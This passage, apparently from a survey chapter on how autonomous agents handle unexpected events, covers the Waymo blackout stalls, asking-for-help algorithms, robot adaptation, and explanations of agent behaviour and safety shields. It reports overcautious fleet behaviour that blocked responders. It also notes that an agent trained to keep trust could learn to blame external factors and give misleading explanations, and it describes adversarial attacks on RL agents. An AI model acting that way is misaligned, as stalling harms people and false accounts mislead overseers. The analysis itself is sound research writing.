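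The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's line for first responders, and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold.

When one car reaches a dark junction, asking for confirmation is a cautious and defensible choice. This had worked in smaller power cuts and at the start of this one. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars at first treated dark junctions as four-way stops and continued their trips. By evening, more and more were asking for confirmation. The procedure failed because the requests were not independent. If 50 hospital carts each need a porter's advice at random times during the week, one porter may be enough. If a power cut makes all 50 ask at once and each call takes three minutes, the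 last cart waits two and a half hours, possibly blocking a fire door.

The standards also lead to different judgments here. The information standard partly excuses an individual car, whose sensors could not show that a third of the city was dark, but not the company, which had that information. A competent human driver would have treated the junction as a four-way stop and gone through when it was clear, as Waymo had designed its cars to do.

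In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer told regulators that the company had biased its cars towards asking remote staff, out of caution during early deployment. The lawyer said Waymo was now making the cars more decisive and less reliant on those staff. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), one change is that during a regional outage, Waymo can now send the whole fleet permission to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking first.

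This should help in the next power cut. But it depends on people at Waymo recognizing the event and having a suitable instruction ready, so it may not help in a different emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who argued that after the cars responded wrongly to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that they would handle an earthquake properly.

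Fixing one kind of failure can also cause the other. Before the 2023 crash, San Francisco had repeatedly criticized Cruise's cars for blocking roads, and Koopman suggests this pressure may be why the car pulled over immediately. A rule that makes cars move sooner would have helped the ambulance in 2025 but injured the woman in 2023. The cases differ in the harm that waiting or moving could do. If a car moves after hitting a possible pedestrian, it may crush someone, while a short wait mostly delays traffic. At a clear junction during a blackout, crossing slowly carries an ordinary risk, and a long wait may block a fire engine.

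### An algorithm for deciding when to ask

Plaut and colleagues' earlier theorem on avoiding catastrophe relied on a mentor. Their paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives a precise procedure for asking a mentor for help. The agent combines an ordinary learning program with a record of the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following.

1. The learning program proposes an action by a weighted vote among candidate policies.
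2. The agent searches its record for states in which the mentor took that same action, and measures the distance from the present state to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε (epsilon), the agent asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor demonstrates, and adds the state and action to its record.
4. If the distance is ε or less, the agent takes the proposed action.

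The agent also asks at random times, even in familiar states, and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answer. This improves its proposals. The record is empty at first, so the agent always begins by asking.

The second step compares the state only with those where the mentor chose the proposed action. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and ε is 0.5 metres. The mentor has held speed 5 metres from the stairs and braked at 3 metres. At 4.7 metres the cart may hold its speed without asking, because the mentor did so at 5 metres, which is within ε. At 3.2 metres it may brake without asking. But it has to ask before holding its speed there, because the mentor braked in the nearby state, and the closest state where the mentor held speed is 1.8 metres away.

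The safety argument relies on local generalization, as in the earlier theorem. A wrong action within the threshold then adds a risk of at most Lε, where L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance. If the learning program proposes at most R wrong actions on average, the total added risk is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,R$$

With L at 0.1, ε at 0.01 and 20 wrong proposals, the limit is 0.02. Halving ε halves the limit, but the agent then needs more answers to cover the same range of states. The maximum number of questions about unfamiliar states grows roughly as 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of state dimensions, so halving ε multiplies this maximum by about 4 with two dimensions and about 1,024 with ten.

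Plaut and colleagues balance the two by making the threshold depend on the total number of steps T:

$$\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$$

With a million steps and two dimensions, ε is 0.01, and the random questions alone take up one step in ten. With ten dimensions, ε is about 0.29, and they take up more than half of all steps.

Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The comparison is demanding because the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow their own paths, so an agent that falls down the stairs at the start loses reward on every later step. But the mentor does not have to be optimal, so the theorem is a mathematical version of the human standard.

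The guarantee also improves faster than the earlier one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the guaranteed rate of questions takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions, compared with about 1,000 times as many in the earlier theorem. In ten dimensions, it still takes about 4 million times as many steps under the newer guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One of its steps takes a great deal of computation. It also needs to measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions, and it must observe the whole state. For example, without a sensor for grip, the cart on the waxed floor would find a close match in its record and not ask for help.

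The assumptions about time are just as strong. In the model, the mentor answers every question before the agent acts, and the world does not change while the agent waits. Cruise's car sent its request and moved before anyone could answer, so it skipped the part of the third step that provides the safety. Waymo's cars did wait, but the answers came late and the waiting did harm. The theorem limits how many questions one agent asks in total, not how many agents ask at once. Anyone applying it to a fleet would first have to account for the length of the queue and the risk of waiting.

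### Working out a response during the emergency

When nobody can answer in time, an agent might try to work out a response itself. Maguire and colleagues tested an early method for this in 2021. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct images from a car's camera on obstacle-free roads. The network reconstructs images poorly when they are very different from those it was trained on, so a large error is a sign of something new. The program fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps ahead. If at least the last three predicted errors exceed a threshold, an emergency module takes over from the driving policy for 30 steps.

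The module tries combinations of steering, throttle and braking, without identifying the obstacle, and looks for those that slow or reverse the rise in the error. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate, from the actions tried so far, how each possible action would affect the error. It explores for the first few steps, then concentrates on whatever seems to work. It gives less weight to older results because the situation changes as the car moves.

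The researchers placed nine unfamiliar obstacles, including a vending machine and a motorcycle, in the path of a simulated car. The table gives the average share of runs in which the car avoided a collision.

| Speed | Emergency method | Random actions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 71% | 24% | 0% |
| 30 km/h | 68.8% | 25% | 0% |

In the faster tests, the researchers triggered the response by hand. The method performed worst on curved roads, and on one of them it succeeded in only 25 percent of runs at the higher speed.

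These results show that the method chose useful actions, but not that it beat a simple fallback, because the tests did not include a car that just brakes hard. At 20 km/h, the alarm came on average about 8 metres before the obstacle. A real car braking hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, would stop in about 2.2 metres. Maguire and colleagues say they were not trying to build the best way for a car to avoid obstacles, and their idea is more relevant where no simple response like braking exists.

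The method also assumes that familiar conditions are safer. Sometimes the error fell sharply because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. The camera faced forwards, so the error could not reflect a vehicle approaching from behind in that lane.

### Adapting to a new body or a new floor

Walking robots now adapt to much larger changes, partly because developers train them under varied conditions. *LocoFormer* (2025) trains one policy on many body shapes with frequent disturbances, and gives it a memory that extends across attempts. It reports that real robots with a locked knee or added weight adapted within seconds, without retraining. One robot learned to walk on its knees within tens of seconds after the researchers cut off its lower legs, a change not included in its training. On stilts, a robot at first only stepped in place, which is harmless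 in a laboratory but could be dangerous halfway across a road.

Designers can avoid this delay by training for faults they can foresee. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a policy for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to handle a sudden loss of power in a joint, and lets the policy adjust the timing of the robot's steps. Because the policy has been trained for this fault, the fault is no longer an unexpected event in the sense used here.

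A robot may take longer to adapt to changes outside its training range. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot had to walk in separate tests with a 15-kilogram load and on an oil-covered plastic sheet. Its original policy, trained with varied simulator settings, failed every trial. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of real data for each condition using 20 different policies, used the data to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, and continued training the policy inside that model. The adapted policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the load and 100 percent on the oil.

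With five trials per condition, those figures mean four and five successes. This is a clear improvement over a policy that always failed, but five out of five is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent. The half hour of data matters more for safety, because the robot has to move around on the oil, and may fall many times, before it can learn to walk on it. A hospital could let a cart practise on a waxed floor in a closed room with no stairs. A cart that first encounters the wax beside the stairwell has about two seconds, so it needs one of the other responses to keep it safe long enough to adapt.

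## Surprise as a reason to ask for an explanation

The right response to an unexpected event often depends on its cause. If the hospital cart slows down although its motor is running normally, the agent has to explain this surprise before it can choose well. If the cart then stops in the middle of the corridor, a porter may be surprised too, and want to know the agent's reason to decide whether to trust it, help it or overrule it.

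### When the world surprises the agent

The detectors of unfamiliar states described earlier only raise an alarm. A prediction-error score rises on a wet floor, but it does not identify water as the cause. Researchers in automated planning developed goal-driven autonomy to go beyond detection. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2016) describes four steps that the agent repeats.

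1. It plans a series of actions and predicts the state of the world after each one.
2. It acts, and compares what it observes with what it predicted.
3. If the two differ, it looks for a cause.
4. If the cause makes the old goal unsuitable, it chooses a new goal and plans again.

An early agent of this kind was ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*.

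According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a mismatch can arise because the agent's model of the world is wrong, because its perception is wrong, or because of a hidden factor. Suppose the cart should be moving at 2 metres per second but its sensor reads 1. The right response depends on the cause. If the motor is weaker than the model assumes, the cart can carry on slowly. If a child is holding on to it, the cart should stop. If the sensor is reading half the true speed, the cart is already going at 2 metres per second. Speeding up until the sensor reads 2 would take the cart to 4 metres per second and increase its stopping distance on a dry floor from 1 metre to 4.

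### The rover in the dune

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) uses a case from Mars to show how diagnosing a surprise can help. In spring 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was not moving as far as expected. Although they could not fully observe its surroundings, they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil, which gave them a basis for a new plan.

NASA JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* describes how the rover escaped from a small dune. It had driven into the dune on 26 April and sunk up to its wheel rims. The team tested ways of getting out, then directed a series of cautious drives from 13 May to 4 June. The wheels turned far enough to cover 192 metres on firm ground before the rover gained enough traction to move one metre. If a rock had been blocking the rover, the operators could have tried steering around it, and if only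 the position estimate had been wrong, the rover would not have needed freeing.

The diagnosis also led the team to drive more cautiously afterwards. SpaceRef quotes a team member as saying that the rover now stopped about every five metres to check for slipping, which was slower but safer.

People made the inference for Opportunity and had weeks to act on it. *DISCOVERHISTORY* describes an algorithm that lets an agent make similar inferences itself. Suppose a simulated rover tries to move one square east but observes that it is still on its original square. The algorithm searches for the history that removes this contradiction with the fewest changes. It can add an event that nobody observed, remove an event that it had assumed, or change what it assumed about a hidden fact at the start. Here it removes the move. A sand pit would explain why the move failed, so the algorithm supposes that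 the square contained one all along. The agent can now plan to dig itself out. Without the inferred pit, it might try the same move again.

Molineaux and colleagues compared this agent with one that also replanned after every surprise but did not look for causes. Both agents attempted 25 random problems in each of two simulated tasks. In a task with three rovers and hidden sand, wind and pits, the explaining agent reached 78.7 percent of its goals and the other agent 65.3 percent. In a task with satellites that could malfunction, the figures were 76.0 and 52.5 percent. When the researchers removed the hidden hazards from the rover task, both agents reached every goal.

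The method has two safety weaknesses. First, the agent assumes that the ground is safe until it gets stuck. Molineaux and colleagues defend this assumption because a rover that suspected pits everywhere might never move. The assumption is reasonable when the rover can use extra energy to dig itself out, but not when a cart could fall down a stairwell. Second, the agent can infer only causes that its designers included in the model, so it may conclude that the motor is weak when a child is holding the cart. Until the cause is clear, the agent needs a fallback that does not depend on the diagnosis.

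Researchers are still developing agents that change their plans in this way. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, 2026) uses differences between expected and actual outcomes to trigger a change of goal. The planner in *R-HTN* (2026) also checks whether its present state, or one it is about to reach, breaks a safety directive. If its route would enter a forbidden zone, it looks for another route that still completes the user's task. Such agents can surprise a person for a good reason that the person does not know.

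### When the agent surprises a person

Foster and Keane argue in *Surprise as a Metacognitive Sense of Explanatory Difficulty* that a person's surprise reflects how hard an event is to explain, not simply how improbable it is. On this theory, a visitor who sees the cart brake at an empty doorway is surprised because he can't think of a reason for it. A nurse who knows that people often rush out of that door is less surprised, even if she has never seen the cart brake there.

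*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested whether surprise makes people want an explanation. The 33 participants read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first, although the cups are on a nearby table, because it cannot open the door while holding them. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

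Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For someone with a 50 percent chance of wanting an explanation, one more point raises that chance to 77 percent, and two more points raise it to 92 percent.

Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation. The scores in the table come from the kitchen study, and the examples show how each kind might apply to the cart at the doorway.

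| What the explanation contains | Example for the cart | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | "People often come out of this door, so I am slowing down." | 4.38 |
| Key factors and an unnecessary action | "People often come out of this door, so I am slowing down. Then I will turn left." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | "The floor is dry, the battery is full, the door is shut and people often come out of it." | 3.88 |
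| Many current intentions | "I will slow down, pass the door, turn left and stop at the ward." | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I am delivering medicines." | 1.59 |
| The action alone | "I am slowing down." | 1.53 |

The low scores make sense, because an onlooker can already see that the cart is slowing down and probably knows its purpose, but not how the two are connected. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) is consistent with this, as its participants rated explanations with richer context as more complete. However, several other differences, including how dependable the robot seemed, were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

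The kitchen study is small, and its participants were volunteers from universities who read descriptions beside a still image rather than standing next to a moving robot. Many of the 120 responses came from the same people, whose answers probably resemble each other, so the interval may be too narrow. The ratings show which explanations people liked, but not whether those explanations improved their decisions.

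Wang, Calandra and Klös turned their results into a simple rule for when a robot should explain its actions. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it gives an explanation and adds the action to the list. This avoids repeating explanations, but it works only if the reason for the action stays the same. If the cart had already explained that it braked because of the door, it would give no explanation when it later braked after the same preceding action because of wax. A safety-critical version would have to track reasons as well as actions. The rule for choosing an explanation's content also requires the robot to have explicit goals and written conditions for its plans, which a neural-network policy lacks.

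### Explaining before or after the surprise

An explanation on request comes only after someone has noticed a problem. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) argue that an agent should anticipate the surprise and explain beforehand. The idea came from watching their own agents. When an agent suddenly changed course, the researchers almost always suspected a fault, then found that it had a good reason, such as an unexpected event or a more urgent task.

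One paper lists seven situations that should trigger an explanation, including acting differently from the past, changing the plan, taking an indirect route, breaking a stated preference, and acting on information that the person doesn't have. For example, a firefighting drone might announce that it is entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds. An early message lets the person change the plan, for instance by sending a different drone. All four participants in the study found the advance explanations useful, but a sample that small is thin evidence of a benefit.

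In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, in which 186 participants watched videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy while an experimenter caused problems. One version of the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. A reactive version waited until an action failed and then named it. A proactive version continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the caddy was within reach, and reported a false one before attempting the action. The table shows how many participants identified the true cause.

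| Problem | Failure reported without a reason | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.66 with no reason given, 4.08 with the reactive explanation and 4.47 with the proactive one. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive explanation.

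The experiment does not show that explaining earlier is better, because the proactive robot also named the cause, while the reactive robot named only the failed action. A robot that explained afterwards but named the cause might have done just as well. The cause matters because it determines what help the robot needs. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that if a robot fails to pick up a screw because the screw is too far away, someone should move the container, but if something is blocking its camera, moving the container won't help.

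Not everyone prefers a robot that takes the initiative. *When May I Help You?* (2026) studied help with puzzles, not explanations. People with experience of robots solved one puzzle much faster when the robot offered help unprompted, but they rated that robot as less intelligent than one that waited.

In an emergency there may be no time to explain before acting. The cart has two seconds before it reaches the stairs, about as long as it takes to say a sentence, so it should brake first and explain while braking or afterward.

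### A correct action that looks like a fault

Suppose the cart detects that its wheels are slipping and correctly parks against the wall. A porter who finds it there may assume it has broken down and restart it, sending it back towards the stairs.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 people played a computer game, fighting fires with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because it was evacuating someone the player could not see. Half the players were told only that the robot was busy, and the others were told about the evacuation. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

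| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation helped trust recover but did little to prevent the initial drop. This is a problem in an emergency, when a person might decide to override the robot within seconds. The evidence for recovery is also weaker than the table suggests. On a longer questionnaire completed before and after the game, trust fell by almost the same amount with a reason (5.8 points) as without one (6.4).

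The players could not override the robot, so the experiment measured trust but not interference. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) observed interference among people using agents that operate websites. Users sometimes stopped an agent before it made a mistake, especially one they could not undo, and particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. That is sensible when the agent is about to fail, but the same habit could interrupt a correct emergency action. Neither study shows how often people interrupt correct actions or how many of these interruptions an explanation would prevent. Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues propose, as a postulate rather than a finding, that a well-timed explanation can reduce the risk in traffic conflicts.

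A bad explanation can make a correct action look wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car always drove correctly. Each person watched the same drive with an accurate explanation, with one that described the right action but gave a wrong reason, and with one that got both wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives average scores for comfort in relying on the car of 4.59, 3.48 and 2.71 respectively. The wrong explanations also made people less confident in the car's driving ability, although the driving had not changed. People may be more likely to override an agent unnecessarily if it acts correctly but explains itself wrongly.

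### A convincing explanation for a wrong action

An explanation can also persuade someone to accept a harmful action. Cruise's car wrongly classified a collision as a side impact and pulled over with a woman underneath it. The car could have announced that it had detected a side impact and was pulling over. That explanation would have accurately reported the software's reasoning and named the key contextual factor, as people prefer.

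Even a true explanation of a failure can mislead. In the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, when the screw bin was empty, the reactive robot said it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. More than half the people who heard this concluded that the bin held screws that the robot had failed to detect. Only 5 percent made that mistake when the robot gave no reason. Across all the problems, the reactive explanation also made people more confident in their answers.

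Several other experiments suggest that people trust machines too easily. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and participants most often concluded that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They tended to trust the robot too much whether it revealed a little or a lot about how it worked. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when a wrong suggestion differed from their first choice, people without experience of AI switched to it 40 percent of the time, and those with experience 32 percent. These figures combine different types of explanation, so they do not measure how much the explanations contributed.

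*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) gives more direct evidence that explanations raise trust. People trusted an optimization program more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was visual, a set of rules or in ordinary language. But their ratings of how understandable and predictable the program was did not rise as consistently, so people can apparently come to trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better.

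Participants in the driving study penalized wrong explanations, probably because they could compare them with what they saw on the road. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss such errors and believe the system. The remote worker who receives a request from a stopped car, or the porter who arrives after the event, may have little to compare the explanation with.

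Trust is therefore a poor target for training. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and gave different reasons. Explanations that blamed external factors restored trust best. An agent rewarded for keeping people's trust could learn to blame external factors, such as the floor, whether or not they were at fault. Language models make fluent explanations easy to produce, but Montese (2026) asks in *Explaining Agent Intentions* whether agents that contain them can always explain their behaviour reliably.

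An explanation helps someone judge an action only if it would be less convincing when the action is wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the cart's unexpected stops are correct, and its explanations convince the porter 95 percent of the time, whether or not the stop is correct. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the stop is correct is still 90 percent. If explanations for wrong stops convinced the porter only 30 percent of the time, the probability would be

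$$\frac{0.9\times0.95}{0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.3}\approx 0.97$$

A robot's explanation can include evidence that the person can check. For example, if the robot says "My wheels slipped three metres from the stairs", a porter can check the floor, whereas "I stopped for safety" would fit any stop, right or wrong.

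## Explaining the risks a learned agent takes

A porter who finds the hospital cart parked against a wall needs to know why it stopped there. The engineer who has to approve the cart before it goes into service needs to know where in the building it takes risks, and how large they are. Neither can read the answer from a neural-network policy, because training adjusts the network's weights to earn reward without recording why one action earned more than another. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that a decision may also depend as much on what the agent expects to happen later as on what it observes now.

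### One decision or a whole policy

Some methods explain one decision at a time. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the action. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action, for example that the robot would have braked if the stairs had been half a metre closer. Reward decomposition splits an action's expected return into parts, such as 8 points for speed and −3 for wear on the brakes.

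Other methods summarize the whole policy. Some train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the network's choices. Others select video clips of the agent's most important decisions, or draw a graph of the situations the agent gets into and how it moves between them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of events.

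An engineer who wants explanations of an agent's individual decisions has to know which decisions to ask about. A summary of the agent's behavior avoids that problem, but it has to leave out some states, possibly including the one that matters.

### Reward and risk on one graph

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, combine the two approaches. Their method starts with a trained policy π and leaves it unchanged. Using records of the policy's behaviour, it trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost:

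$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

If a violation counts as 1 and ends the episode, Q_risk is the probability that the agent will break the safety rule, with later violations counting for less. A shield's figure is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible after the present action, while Q_risk is the risk if it carries on as usual. In the earlier example of 100 slow moves, the shield's figure for the first move is 0.5 percent, but Q_risk without discounting would be 39 percent.

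The program then groups similar states, using descriptions that people supply, such as "near the stairs". Each group becomes a node in a graph, and arrows show which actions lead from one group to another and how often. These steps come from CAPS, an earlier method by the same research group. xSRL adds the average estimates of reward and risk to each node. If the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow also shows whether that policy or the ordinary one usually chooses the action.

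Averaging can hide the states an engineer most needs to find. If a node contains 99 states with a risk of 0.1 percent and one with a risk of 90 percent, its average risk is about 1 percent, so the node will not stand out.

Shefin and colleagues use the graph to look for weak points and repair them.

1. They run the agent for 500 episodes, draw the graph and mark the states where Q_risk exceeds a threshold.
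2. They run it for another 500 episodes. In the marked states, an adversarial policy sometimes replaces the agent's action with a harmful one.
3. They draw a second graph and compare it with the first to see where the risk has risen.
4. They add a shield that hands control to a separately trained safety policy whenever Q_risk is too high.
5. They draw the graph again to check the patched agent.

In a simulated task where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, attacks at a rate of 50 percent in the high-risk states reduced safety by about 72 percent. Safety is the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. The patched agents withstood the same attacks better.

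This experiment does not show that safety is "a product of explainability", as the paper's subtitle claims. The improvement came from the shield and the safety policy, and the shield uses Q_risk directly, so the patched agent would behave the same way without the graph. The 72 percent fall shows that the agent was vulnerable, but it would be evidence for the graph only if attacks in randomly chosen states did less damage. Estimating risk clearly helped. Showing the estimates to an engineer might help them choose the threshold or decide that a patch is needed, but that is a separate question.

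### What people understood from the graph

Shefin and colleagues also tested the explanations on 270 people, 30 for each combination of three kinds of explanation and three patched agents. Participants watched videos of an agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a patch. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Finally, they chose the safer of two agents, only one of which had a patch. The last column averages the results for the three patched agents.

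| What participants saw | Correct answers, unpatched agent | Correct answers, patched agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph of the whole policy (CAPS) | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Both graphs worked better than estimates for single states, but adding the estimates to the graph made little difference. For patched agents, the gain of 3.7 points is ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The plain graph did slightly better for choosing the safer agent.

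Every participant saw one of the explanations, so the study cannot show whether any of them is better than none. Participants may also have been able to identify the safer agent from the videos alone, since these showed the unpatched agent failing.

### Three trees for one shield

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the shield instead of the policy. A shield is usually a long table of states and permitted actions, which is almost as hard to read as a neural network. The method turns this table into three levels of explanation, using the same model and risk calculation that produced the shield.

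The first level is a decision tree that sorts states into four classes. Two are the "dangerous" and "unsafe" states defined earlier. The remaining states are safe if every action has an acceptable risk, and critical if only some actions do. For the hospital cart, a corridor tile where the shield permits slow moves but blocks fast ones is critical, and the tile beside the top step is dangerous.

The second level is a tree that shows which actions the shield permits in the current kind of state. The third level shows what could happen after a forbidden action, assuming the agent takes that action once and then the safest available action at every later step.

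In the main example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres; beyond that, it would also allow keeping the same speed. The third tree shows that at its present speed the vehicle would next be at position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

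When outcomes are partly random, the third tree shows the most probable sequences that end in a violation. Sequences are added until their total probability exceeds the shield's threshold. In a simulation of a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the threshold was 7.5 percent, and the sequences for one forbidden move added up to 8 percent. That is enough to justify blocking the move, but the full risk may be higher because the tree can leave out other sequences that end in a violation.

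The table compares the size of the shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The first four tasks involve driving on a motorway without coming too close to other vehicles.

| Task | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
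| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Using a single tree accounts for most of the reduction in size. In the largest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the shield, and the first two levels together are about five times smaller than that tree. Some trees are much larger than average. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes.

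Small trees depend on well-chosen questions. For the motorway tasks, a person had to devise the question of how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues found that one more such question would drastically shrink the largest first-level tree, but writing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measure explainability by tree size and leave a test with people to future work. It is therefore unknown whether an operator could use a tree with 57 nodes in an emergency, even though it is much smaller than a table with 232,216 entries.

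### The shield's blind spots

The trees classify every state in the model exactly as the shield does, so they reproduce its mistakes. On the wet floor described earlier, the true risk of a slow move is 5 percent, but the shield calculates 0.5 percent and allows it. The second-level tree therefore lists the slow move as permitted. The third level contains no warning, because the program builds that tree only for forbidden actions. An engineer who checks whether the cart may move will see a clear and accurate explanation of the shield's decision, but no sign that the risk was miscalculated.

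People can spot unsafe rules in a readable shield. Suppose the tree shows that a cart moving at 2 metres per second may hold its speed until it is 1 metre from the stairs. A cleaner who knows how slippery wax is might object to that distance, which nobody would have noticed in a table with thousands of rows. An explanation can make an agent safer in this way, but only if someone with the relevant knowledge reads the tree before an accident and recognises the danger.

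The trees also do not explain why the policy chooses one permitted action over another. If the cart has learned to stay parked all day, for example, they show only that parking is allowed. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states the policy visits most often. This should make those explanations clearer for everyday use, but an unexpected event is likely to put the agent in a state it seldom visits.

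### Whether an explanation matches the agent

An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the agent. Researchers call the degree of agreement fidelity or faithfulness. For a readable copy of a policy, *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{copy}}(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

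The bold 1 equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they do not. A high fidelity score does not rule out a dangerous error. Suppose a decision tree matches the cart's policy in 990 of 1,000 states. In the other ten, the cart is beside the stairs, and the tree brakes where the policy accelerates. The tree's fidelity is 99 percent, but anyone who relied on the tree would approve a cart that drives down the stairs.

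The graphs in xSRL score much lower than that. They predicted 63.4 percent of the original agent's actions in normal conditions and 42.8 percent under attack. They were least accurate for the three patched agents, the ones a developer would want to deploy, predicting only 32 to 34 percent of their actions. The normalized error in estimated risk ranged from 33 to 63 percent across the five tests. The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5 percent, but only one of the five tests had an error that low.

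*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes another check, which replaces a model's learned parameters with random ones and generates the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot reflect what the model learned. A change does not prove that the explanation is faithful to the model, so the paper also recommends examining the model's accuracy.

### Explanations in unfamiliar conditions

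Even a perfectly faithful explanation may apply only to the conditions that produced it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room maze. Participants watched ten clips of the agent, then predicted what it would do from a different room, where it usually failed. They chose from three videos, so random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

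People who had watched randomly selected clips from training were right only 4 percent of the time, and those who had watched clips of the decisions the agent was most certain about were right 15 percent of the time. The viewers did far worse than if they had guessed, even though every clip accurately showed the agent's behaviour. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

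Their remedy is to steer the agent into parts of the environment it does not normally visit and film what it does there. This raised the score to 36 percent, much better than 4 percent but hardly better than guessing. Each group had only ten people. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, and all three kinds of clip gave scores between 63 and 69 percent.

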